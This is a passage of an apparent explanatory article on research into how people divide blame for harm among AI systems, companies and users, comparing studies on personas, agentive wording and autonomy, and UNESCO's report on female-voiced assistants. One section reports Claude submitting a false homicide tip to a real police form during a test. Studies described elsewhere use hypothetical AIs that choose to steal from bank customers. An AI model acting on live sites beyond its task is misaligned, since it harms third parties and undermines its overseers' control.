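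The drop in the company's blame in Study 3 could also be chance. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so halve the *p*-value. These gave .04 for the rise in the AI's blame and .045 for the drop in the company's, and two-tailed tests would give about .08 and .09. A one-tailed test is reasonable for the AI, because Joo had predicted from the start that its blame would rise. It is harder to defend for the company, because Joo had predicted that some human party would benefit but not which one, although Study 1 had by then pointed to the company. Study 3 compared the two groups on five parties, so one result near the threshold is not very surprising.

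The study was also too small to reliably detect effects of this size. Joo planned it to detect a *d* of 0.5, but the differences were about 0.35, which would require roughly 250 people in a two-tailed test. Tony's share varied so much between participants (a standard deviation of 13.5 around an average of 10.2) that many people must have given the AI next to nothing while a few gave it a lot. The rise might therefore reflect a minority who took the persona seriously.

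Even at face value, the shift is modest. The company's share fell by 6.3 points, but the AI's rose by only 4.4, and most of the rest went to the programmer. Videy and its management team together still had 53 percent of the responsibility with Tony, compared with 60 percent with the plain AI. In all three studies, the AI was assigned the least responsibility on average of any party, with or without a personality. Joo calls the findings an initial sign that scapegoating is possible and urges caution because they depend on how the study measured blame.

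### What the persona contained

Tay and Tony each combined several features. Tay had a name, a gender, a height, an age, hobbies, a pet and a favourite film. The wording also differed. In the plain version, the university used a program to determine the order of vaccination, while in the other version "Tay determined the order". This wording alone might have made the AI seem more like the one who made the decision.

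Tony had fewer hobbies, but the story stated outright that Tony could make intentional decisions. On the path model, judgments of blame depend heavily on whether an agent acted intentionally. Joo then checked whether the persona had worked by asking, among other things, how far the AI was aware of its surroundings and could make intentional decisions. Participants who had read about Tony had just been told the answer, so their higher ratings may partly reflect careful reading. Their extra blame may have more to do with the claimed abilities than with personal details such as the guitar.

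Because Joo changed these features together, the experiments cannot show the effect of any one of them, including gender. Both characters were men, with no female or genderless character for comparison, and the plain versions lacked a name and hobbies as well as a gender.

The personas were also unlike those of most products. Few companies give an assistant a dog and a favourite film, although Woolworths gave its assistant, Olive, a mother. More companies claim that their software can decide and plan, and they may do so without giving it a persona. Tay and Tony therefore tell a company little about whether a friendly name will protect it from blame or get its assistant blamed, since the other details could have caused either result.

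### An artist's software and a partner in a game

Two further experiments, one on art and one on a money game, support parts of Joo's findings. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's promoted as the work of an algorithm and sold for $432,500 in 2018. But the Paris collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using lightly adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who received none of the money.

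Participants in the first study read about an AI system that makes art. In one version the art sold at a prestigious auction house, and in the other it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants who rated the AI as more human-like than the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest. The correlation between seeing the AI as human-like and holding it responsible was stronger when the outcome was bad (0.50) than when it was good (0.21).

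People who saw a more human-like AI gave more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm and to the crowd whose work had supplied its material, and about the same to the artist. They did not take responsibility away from anyone, and nearly all the ratings rose, so they must have rated each party separately.

In the second study, Epstein and colleagues described the AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist itself. Participants who read the second description gave the AI and the technologist more responsibility and the artist less. They also assigned the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one when they divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans. Both patterns held whether the outcome was good or bad.

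This is better evidence of a transfer than Joo's, because a human lost responsibility on a scale that did not force anyone to lose any. But that person was the artist, who had used the system and so was closer to a deployer or a user than to a maker. The technologist, the closest match to a maker, gained responsibility. Readers may also have been partly right to hold the artist less responsible, because the second description had the AI acting independently, which left the artist with less to do. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the AI's independence together with the human-like language and cannot say which one mattered.

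Joo and Epstein and colleagues both found that people hold an AI more responsible when it is presented as a character or an agent, but do not hold the person who wrote the software less responsible. In both of Joo's experiments, the programmer received slightly more blame when the AI had a personality, though not significantly more. Their findings on companies can't be compared because Epstein and colleagues did not include one.

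Kawai and colleagues studied a case in which it was unclear who had caused the bad result. They had 48 Japanese adults in their twenties play ten rounds of a money game with each of three partners: a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, the player and the partner separately chose to take more or give way, and the two choices together set the payments. The partners' choices came in a random order, regardless of what the player did. The researchers told players, falsely, that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average, a sum that nobody reached. Each player then rated their own responsibility and the partner's.

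Players who saw more capacity to feel in the robot gave it more of the responsibility relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34), and players who saw more capacity to think and plan in it gave it less (−0.43). The correlations for the computer were in the same directions but too weak to distinguish from chance. Kawai and colleagues conclude that the process differs between robots and computers, but with 48 players the difference may be only a matter of degree.

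Joo also found that perceived feeling predicted blame better than perceived planning and awareness did. In Study 1, one extra point of perceived feeling went with about 4 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, compared with about 1 for perceived planning and awareness. In Kawai and colleagues' game, however, a more capable-seeming robot received less responsibility. The likely reason is that Joo's readers knew what the AI had done, whereas the players had to work out who had played badly, and Kawai and colleagues had expected players in that situation to suspect a capable-seeming robot less. By the same logic, someone who follows a capable-sounding assistant's instructions and gets a bad result might blame themselves.

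None of these links between mind and blame is strong, and anthropomorphism was only weakly linked to blaming the AI among Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors.

The game also came close to testing a persona directly. Kawai and colleagues told players that the robot and the computer both used artificial intelligence from Osaka University and read the player's face through a camera. The robot also had a body, moved its neck, nodded and said, "Nice to meet you; I will do my best." Players rated the robot's responsibility at 3.02 out of 7 and the computer's at 3.10, so the greeting and the body made no measurable difference. They rated their own responsibility higher, at 4.33 with the robot and 3.88 with the computer. Kawai and colleagues point out that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves and that the players lost only a few hundred yen. They did not ask players to rate Osaka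 University's responsibility.

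## Does it matter whether reports say "the AI did it" or "the company's software did it"?

Joo changed both the persona and the grammar of the vaccine story. Journalists and press officers face the same choice of wording whenever software causes harm. They can use agentive wording, such as "the assistant recommended", which makes the AI the doer, or they can write "the company's software produced". If this choice affects whom readers blame, companies might escape some blame without designing a persona.

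### Mrs. Smith and the candle

Psychologists first tested agentive wording on accidents with a human cause. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students an account of a restaurant fire. Mrs. Smith stands up after dinner, her napkin catches light on a candle, and she reaches for it. In one version "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too!" In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too!" Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and describe the same damage, but only the agentive version includes Mrs. Smith in the clause, as the person acting on the candle and tablecloth.

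Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale, a *d* of 0.53). They thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 the restaurant wanted for the damage, compared with $689 in the other group. In a second study, 179 students first learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned. The agentive wording still raised the payment, from $578 to $731, about equally whether the panel's score was low, medium or high. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić repeated both studies in English and Croatian (*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, 2022). Petersen and Almor report that the finding held (*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, 2025).

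In a third study, Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Participants read either that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and many also watched the video. They then divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake's share was 39 percent when the text said he tore the bodice and 30 percent when it said the bodice tore. Watching the video did not change the effect.

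Timberlake's extra blame came almost entirely out of the share people assigned to chance, which fell from 43 to 34 percent. The wording did not change Jackson's share or the fine that people thought the broadcaster, CBS, should pay. So agentive wording clearly raised the blame on the doer without reducing the penalty people wanted for the company.

People's judgments about an event can also affect how they describe it. In an experiment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it in their own words. Those who thought the person had acted intentionally were more likely to use agentive verbs. Fausey and Boroditsky also studied the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913. Cases whose records contained "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for "it broke", but witnesses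 may have used "broke it" more often about guiltier defendants. Similarly, a reporter who writes that an AI "lied" may already think of it as a culprit.

### When the subject of the sentence is a machine

English sentences can also put a thing in the doer's place, which linguists call grammatical metaphor. Petersen and Almor illustrate it with an invented product. "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" and "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors" describe the same events, but only the second credits the software. AI companies write this way about both successes and failures. Google has announced that its Gemini model can "understand, explain and generate high-quality code", and OpenAI has warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

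*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, warns that sentences such as "AI makes a decision" make responsibility look more ambiguous than saying that a company "configured, tested, and deployed" a model with known limits. The sentence merges the software generating an output with an institution deciding to act on it. It also omits the people who chose the training data, the objective and the threshold at which the output counts as a yes. The commentary recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software and keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect.

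That is sound advice for drafting a statute, where a vague subject can leave it unclear who has to comply. But the commentary's evidence about readers concerns trust and how human a system seems, not whether they blame companies less. Two experiments have tested that, with different results.

### Dr. A.I. and the dangerous cold cure

Petersen and Almor gave students at the University of South Carolina a story about Dr. A.I., a language model from the company Health A.I. Several people followed its advice on treating a common cold and ended up in hospital, and one died. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice based on "what it knew" about users, and "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the company created Dr. A.I., the advice drew on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

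The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100, and rated their own experience with AI on the same scale. Of the 157 recruits, 122 finished the survey and could retell the story well enough to count. The averages hardly differed:

| Party | Agentive wording (57 students) | Instrument wording (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
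| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average rating was slightly higher with the agentive wording, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor predicted. They argue that averages are a poor guide because the ratings clustered at a few values. For the AI, 16 students answered 0, 12 answered 50 and 11 answered 100, so the students seem to have disagreed about whether software can be responsible at all.

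Petersen and Almor therefore used ordinal models, which treat the ratings as ordered levels and estimate how far each factor, including a student's experience with AI, pushes people towards higher ones. The clearest result was that students with less experience held the AI more responsible (*p* < .001), whichever wording they read. The AI's average rating fell from 60 among the least experienced quarter of the sample to 34 among the most experienced.

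Less experienced students held the AI more responsible when they read the agentive version, and more experienced students did not (*p* = .032 for the interaction). In the statistical model, students held the company less responsible when they read the agentive version (*p* = .036), and this drop was larger among the more experienced students (*p* = .015). Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from overblaming the AI but not from underblaming its maker.

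The published coefficients leave some doubt about the company result. In the models for both the AI and the company, the coefficient for wording is negative and the coefficient for its interaction with experience is positive. For the AI, these signs must mean that the instrument wording lowered its responsibility among inexperienced students, since that is the reported finding. If Petersen and Almor coded the wordings the same way for the company, inexperienced students held it more responsible when they read the agentive version, and only experienced students held it less responsible. That would agree with the raw averages but not with their statement that students at every level of experience assigned the company less responsibility.

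The study has several other weaknesses. "Experienced" is relative, because the median student rated their experience at 10 out of 100. Petersen and Almor stopped collecting data when the estimated effect size settled, rather than fixing the sample size in advance, and 122 people is a small sample for detecting an effect that depends on a second variable. The two stories also differ in more than grammar, since only the agentive one uses the word "error" and describes Dr. A.I. as trying. Both end with the families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have reminded all the participants who was responsible.

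Petersen and Almor also take the interaction as a sign that agentive wording works by making people anthropomorphize the AI. They did not ask how much of a mind students saw in Dr. A.I., and a questionnaire on the general tendency to anthropomorphize did not improve their predictions. They cite two robot studies by Kopp and colleagues as preliminary support. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when it was described as "Paul," waiting patiently through the lunch break, than when it was described as "UR-5," in idle mode, but technology students did not. Those studies changed the robot's name along with the verb, and they measured impressions of the robot, not blame.

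### Seven pages of background reading

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited US adults without a background in computer science, and 815 passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

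Each packet came in two versions. The human-like version used verbs associated with people and made the AI the doer. The plain version avoided both, so a sentence about how models "think and make the decisions they do" became one about "the mechanisms behind them". The plain packet on recommendation systems often named companies as the doers, for instance saying that they "strongly influence" what people buy. The difference between the two versions of that packet is therefore close to the difference between "the AI did it" and "the company's software did it", although these articles did not report a harm.

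Before and after reading, participants judged six short stories in which someone used an AI system and something went wrong. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. For each story, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, without ties. On average, they put the user first and the AI last. The human-like packets barely changed this. The AI's average rank moved from 2.17 to 2.19 after the human-like articles on language models, and from 2.18 to 2.25 after the plain ones.

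Hou and colleagues analysed the changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 6 in favour of no effect means the data are six times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of about a quarter of a rank, roughly the size the researchers thought worth noticing. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and anything between one third and 3 is inconclusive.

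| Party ranked | All packets | Language models only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| AI system | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |

Across all the packets, there is moderate evidence that human-like wording did not change any party's responsibility, or changed it only slightly. The evidence is weaker for language models alone, the technology closest to Dr. A.I., and the results there for the user and the AI are inconclusive. When Hou and colleagues repeated that analysis assuming any effect would be half as large, the result for the developer also became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore evidence against a sizeable effect, but it does not rule out a small one.

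Another 97 people read alarming articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether one session could change people's opinions. The articles changed their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing. For their rankings of the user and the developer, the evidence favoured no change by factors of 4.83 and 3.27, and the result for the AI was inconclusive. The check therefore doesn't show that one session can change these responsibility rankings.

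Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also found no overall effect. Inie and colleagues (2024) compared people's trust in AI products described in human-like and plain terms, and Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" for AI in cars. Both studies suggest that the effect may depend on the product, the wording and the outcome, but they examined how people evaluate a product, not whom they blame for a harm.

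### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference may be where the wording appeared. Petersen and Almor changed the account of the harm itself, as Fausey and Boroditsky had done with the fire. Hou and colleagues changed only the background reading, and everyone then judged identically worded harm stories. Some of those stories described the AI as the one acting, as in "the chatbot gives incorrect information". How a particular accident is worded may affect readers' judgments of it, even if the wording of a general article doesn't affect how they judge the next accident.

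The measures also differ. A ranking without ties works like a blame share but is much coarser. Suppose someone assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the company, 20 to the AI and 10 to the user, and a new description changes this to 45, 40 and 15. The company's share falls by 25 points, but the ranking stays the same. Petersen and Almor's separate scales from 1 to 100 could register such a change, but their raw averages still showed almost none.

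Differences between the samples explain the studies' disagreement about the AI, but not their disagreement about the developer. In Hou and colleagues' study, 89 percent of participants had used a chatbot and 41 percent dealt with AI frequently or very frequently. If agentive wording makes only novices blame the AI more, it should have had little effect on this group, which is what the study found. But Petersen and Almor found that agentive wording reduced the responsibility people assigned to the company more as their experience increased, so participants in the larger study should also have held the developer less responsible. They did not, and every comparison gave moderate evidence against an effect on the developer.

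Neither experiment tested repeated exposure. Hou and colleagues suggest that human-like language might affect readers slowly, through thousands of sentences over several years. Their participants had presumably read many such sentences before the study, so a few more pages in either style may have done little to strengthen or weaken any effect.

The disagreement could also come from chance. The Dr. A.I. result depends on a few *p*-values between .01 and .04 in a small sample, so a larger repeat might well not find it. The larger experiment deserves more weight on whether everyday human-like language about AI changes whom people hold responsible, and it found little change, at least immediately. The smaller study is the only direct evidence on agentive wording in a report of an actual harm. A far better test would have hundreds of readers each read one of two reports that differ only in who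 is named as the doer, then rate each party separately.

### Rewriting a headline

Newspapers faced this choice of wording in the autumn of 2026. On 18 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One was a Philadelphia police page asking for tips about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form as if it might know something. The police later found the message in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

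Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the message mentioned "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's shorter title for the story was "Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case". It presents Claude as the one acting and Anthropic only as its owner. The title is accurate about what produced the message, but it doesn't mention a test, so a reader could picture an assistant that decided by itself to contact the police.

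A simple rewrite with the company as the subject would be "Anthropic sends false homicide tip to Philadelphia police". This wrongly suggests that someone at Anthropic wrote the message or knew about it. On the path model, the wording leads readers to ask about intention and motive, which would make the company look far worse than the facts justify.

"Anthropic let AI software it was testing send police a false homicide tip" is longer and fairer than Fortune's title, because it leads readers to treat the false tip as unintentional. It also replaces the name Claude with "AI software", so an experiment comparing the two titles could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the verb.

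Anthropic's own account supports both kinds of headline. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists, among four types of behaviour, "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", which attributes the lapse to the model. However, Bot Mutiny also quotes the report on the test instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic wrote those instructions and gave the model access to live websites. It has since switched off that access for its internal evaluations.

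Other outlets worded it differently. The headline of CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) gives the source of the tip as "Anthropic AI", which could mean either the company or its product. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, says the model submitted the tip. Read literally, the article's summary line also says the model failed to inform the police "for months". Only Anthropic could have told them, so the sentence attributes the company's own omission to its software.

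In a statement quoted by Fortune, by contrast, the police asked "technology companies", not Claude, to prevent their systems from submitting false information.

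## Does what the assistant does matter more than how human it seems?

Anthropic's instructions to Claude did not rule out submitting forms, so blame for the false tip may depend less on the name Claude than on how much Anthropic let the software decide. Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own means or goals instead of carrying out instructions. The path model ties blame to what an agent intended or could have prevented, so under that model autonomy should matter a great deal. The experiments by Joo and by Epstein and colleagues can't show how much, because they changed persona and autonomy together. A cleaner test would vary the autonomy of an AI that has no persona.

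### Who chose the goal and who chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies of this kind with people in the UK and the US. The AI in their stories has no name, voice or gender. It deals with a user and ends up stealing money from a bank's customers. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

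In Study 1, 50 people read that the user had asked the AI only to make money quickly and that the AI had picked the illegal method by itself. They blamed the AI more than the user (78 against 45). To explain their ratings, they most often cited intention or foresight (26 percent of explanations), followed by autonomy (20 percent) and norm-breaking (18 percent).

Study 2, with about 160 people, varied what the user decided and what the AI decided. When the user chose both the goal and the illegal means, average blame was 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the user chose only the goal and the AI chose the means, average blame was 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. In a third version, the user mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign but asked for nothing, and the AI then set out to gain money and influence. Average blame was almost the same as in the second version, at 73 for the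 AI and 49 for the user.

People seem to care who chose the wrongful method but hardly care who chose the goal behind it. Carro and Lagnado had expected blame to shift gradually. Oddly, a user who asked for nothing received as much blame as one who told the AI to make money. Ratings of the user who asked for nothing averaged 49 but varied widely, so people probably disagreed a good deal.

The AI received much more blame when it chose the means (*d* = 0.86). In Joo's study, the difference between Tony and a plain AI was about 0.35, and some of that may have come from the statement that Tony could make decisions. The two studies used different stories and scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that autonomy affects blame more than persona does.

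The stories differed in more than autonomy. The user who ordered the theft was described as "malicious", so the fall in the user's blame from 87 to 50 partly reflects the user's better conduct in the second story. The rise in the AI's blame from 47 to 74 is a better measure of autonomy's effect, but the wording may have contributed to it, because the second story said that the AI "took the initiative". Such agentive wording is hard to avoid when describing an autonomous system.

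### The same act by a person and by a machine

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person carried out the theft. They compared the 160 new participants' ratings with those from Study 2.

| Role in the story | Blame when an AI had this role | Blame when a person had this role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the theft | 57 | 87 |
| Carried out the order | 47 | 87 |
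| Set only the goal | 26 | 50 |
| Chose the theft and carried it out | 74 | 94 |

People blamed the person more than the AI for the same act in every row. Someone who followed an order to steal received as much blame as someone who gave one. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could have refused, whereas an AI under orders seems to have had no real choice. The figures fit this reasonably well, because the gap between person and AI narrows from 40 points when they followed an order to 20 when they chose the theft themselves. But even when told that the AI decided for itself, people still blamed it less than a person, which agrees with Stuart and Kneer's finding that a robot got less blame than an employee for the same decision.

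Whether a teammate is a person or an AI also affects how much blame a human worker receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told 1,801 people across four studies about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide the blame between the two, so the result is a blame share. In the second study, the human employee received about 65 of the 100 points when paired with an AI and 51 to 54 when paired with a human colleague.

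The employee's perceived autonomy relative to the teammate's accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference. Nyilasy and colleagues measured autonomy without varying it, so this is weaker evidence than Carro and Lagnado's. In another of their studies, ratings of the teammate's mind did not account for the effect. They also found that participants who imagined being the employee took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, so users might blame themselves for an assistant's mistake. Participants could not use the slider to blame the bank or the company that had supplied the AI.

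### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado's Study 4 did include the developer. Its 160 participants read the story with one added detail. In the version where the user ordered the theft, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and had released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the means, the developer had skipped adequate security tests.

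| Party | Blame when the user ordered the theft | Blame when the AI chose the means |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

The developer was far from the theft in the chain of events, but people still judged it highly causal (78 and 82 out of 100). When the AI chose the means, they blamed the developer more than anyone else. The AI had more autonomy in that version and received 19 points more blame than in the other, but the developer received no less. However, both versions described something the developer had done wrong, and real users seldom know what testing a company did. The study didn't include a careful developer for comparison, so it can't show how much of the blame came from negligence and how much from simply having built the system.

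Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those from Study 2, whose story had no developer. When the AI chose the means, adding a developer lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 38 and the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised to go shopping. Ratings of the AI did not change reliably. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

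That conclusion goes a little too far. The AI's average causal rating also fell, from 80 to 73, and the user's did not fall by reliably more. The user's drop was only just significant (*p* = .04). A safer reading is that people who learn about a negligent developer become more lenient towards the user, but not much more lenient towards the AI.

Study 5 divided the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, people blamed the tool (79) more than the model (70), perhaps because it was closer to the harm. They also blamed the user much less than when the story described a single system (28 versus 50), although everyone in the story behaved the same way. A company that describes its product as several cooperating components may change how people judge its users, even if the product has no persona.

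### A driving aid that decides nothing

If people assigned responsibility based only on autonomy, they would assign none to an AI that only gives warnings. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested this with 746 people. In the story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's AI assistant is either switched off or helping, and the story ends with a crash or near miss. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately on a scale from −100 to 100.

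When there was a crash, switching the assistant on raised its responsibility rating by 47 points and lowered the driver's by 28, though the driver was still rated much more responsible. When there was no crash, switching it on raised the assistant's rating by 137 points, to about the same level as the driver's. People gave the active assistant 86 points more responsibility for the good outcome than for the bad one, while the driver's rating barely depended on the outcome. Longin and colleagues note that people also tend to give human advisers more credit than blame.

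Participants agreed throughout that the assistant was a tool. Longin and colleagues then reran the crash story with 194 new people, replacing the AI with a mechanical warning system that did the same job. Switching this system on did not raise its responsibility. The driver's responsibility rating was 17 points lower with the system on, a difference that was not reliable in their statistical model, so any working aid may relieve the driver a little. Only the aid that people knew to be AI took on responsibility of its own. The AI aid could not steer and had no name, so apparent intelligence seems to be enough for some responsibility, even without autonomy or a persona.

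The experiment also tested the effect of voice. Half of the participants read that the assistant gave spoken instructions, and the other half that it made the steering wheel vibrate. Longin and colleagues thought a voice might make the assistant seem more like another agent, but the estimated overall difference in ratings was close to zero, with a margin of about 20 points either way on the 200-point scale. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

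The result implies that a warning in words does not attract more blame than a warning without them. It is much weaker evidence about Alexa or Siri, because participants only read that the assistant spoke and heard no tone, accent or gender. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who received spoken answers found the system more human-like. Longin and colleagues also did not test whether a name, the word "I" or months of conversation would make a difference.

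### The picture of a robot

Appearance was the first human-like feature proposed to change moral judgment. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) tested this with pictures. It used the same kind of runaway-train dilemma as Lee and colleagues, in which a repairman, a repair robot or an AI could divert the train, saving four miners but killing one. For the robot, some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one, with identical text.

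In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the repairman more for diverting the train (48 out of 100) than for doing nothing (28). They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31) than for diverting the train (24). The humanoid robot's pattern resembled the repairman's. Malle and Scheutz took this as the first demonstration that a robot's looks affect moral judgments about it. They suggested that a drawing of a mechanical robot makes people expect cold calculation, so they blame the robot less for sacrificing one life to save four.

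The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (*p* = .11). A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern, and a third, with 423, found it only weakly. The AI with no robot body, drawn as a stationary machine, received about the same pattern of blame as the human, which would not be expected if blame simply depended on how human-like an agent seemed. In each experiment, 23 to 36 percent of participants rejected the machines as proper targets of blame. Many of them gave a rating of zero, and some held the programmers responsible instead.

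The pictures, if they had any effect, changed which decision people blamed rather than simply adding blame. A humanoid appearance may have changed what people thought the robot ought to do, which depends on the choice the robot faced.

### Can a persona be separated from autonomy?

Researchers can vary autonomy without a persona, as Carro and Lagnado did. Varying the persona without affecting perceived autonomy is harder, because a persona can suggest that a system makes its own decisions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tests this with a fictional assistant called Corion. In one experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had emotions and senses or that it had neither. The text didn't mention independence, but people told that Corion had emotions and senses rated its autonomy 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than the others did. In a matching experiment,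 describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its capacity to feel by 30 points.

Some of the 37 points may come from the comparison group, who read about an unusually lifeless assistant: they were told that Corion could not perceive the world at all. The effect also shrank in two larger experiments, where participants read explicit statements about both feelings and independence. The statement about independence explained 62 to 73 percent of the remaining variation in perceived autonomy, while the one about feelings explained only 4 or 5 percent. People apparently infer autonomy from a persona mostly when nobody tells them what the system can do, which is the usual situation for a customer. These experiments did not measure blame.

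A driving simulation in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) comes closest to holding autonomy constant and measuring blame. It compared a self-driving car with one that also had a name, Iris, a gender and a voice. According to ISPR's *Cars Are Social Actors* (2014), the simulation included an unavoidable crash that was clearly another car's fault, and people in the Iris car blamed their own car less than people in the unnamed car did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* adds that they also blamed related entities less.

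Here the persona reduced blame, probably because people trusted Iris to be competent. The car was easier to forgive because it did not cause the accident, and the effect might reverse if Iris had made the mistake. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a persona simply adds to the effect of autonomy on blame.

A story can therefore separate persona from autonomy by stating exactly what the system decided, but the two are much harder to separate in a product. Olive's talk of its mother probably came from an old decision tree that made no choices, but a customer could easily have assumed that Olive was choosing what to say.

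## What did UNESCO say about female-voiced assistants, and how well is it supported?

Most of the best-known assistants of the 2010s had a woman's name, a woman's voice or both. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, criticised this practice in *I'd Blush if I Could*, a May 2019 report by Mark West, Rebecca Kraut and Han Ei Chew. The German government funded the research, and UNESCO published the report with the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance of public and private organisations that encourages women and girls to go into science and technology. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* (2020), UNESCO counted more than 600 media reports about *I'd Blush if I Could*.

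According to EQUALS's summary of *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), the title is the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch. By April 2019, a month before publication, Apple had replaced the reply with "I don't know how to respond to that". EQUALS thought the change left Siri as submissive as it had been since 2011.

### One essay in a report on digital skills

Most of *I'd Blush if I Could* is about education. A policy paper sets out how far women lag behind men in digital skills and what governments could do about it. The first essay discusses why countries with more gender equality have fewer women taking advanced technology degrees. GCED Clearinghouse gives the example of Belgium, where women are 6 percent of computing and communications graduates, compared with 58 percent in the United Arab Emirates. Only the second essay, which EQUALS calls a "think piece", deals with assistants.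 In it, West and colleagues relied on examples and other people's research and did not run an experiment.

UNESCO made four main claims about assistants, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that most assistants are female by default, which anyone can check by switching them on. The second is that assistants respond submissively to abuse. Checking this requires a record of their replies and some judgment about what counts as submissive. The third is that this teaches people to expect subservience from women, and testing it would require observing how people treat women afterwards. The fourth, that assistants make women "the face of glitches and errors", is the most relevant to blame.

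UNESCO's recommendations followed from these claims. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default, program them to discourage gendered insults, and help more women and girls gain advanced technical skills. SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality* adds that UNESCO wanted companies to explore a neutral "machine gender" and make their systems interoperable, presumably so that customers could change assistants more easily. GCED Clearinghouse describes these as the first recommendations from a UN agency on giving AI a gender. Another 15 concerned digital skills.

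### Default voices and the reasons for them

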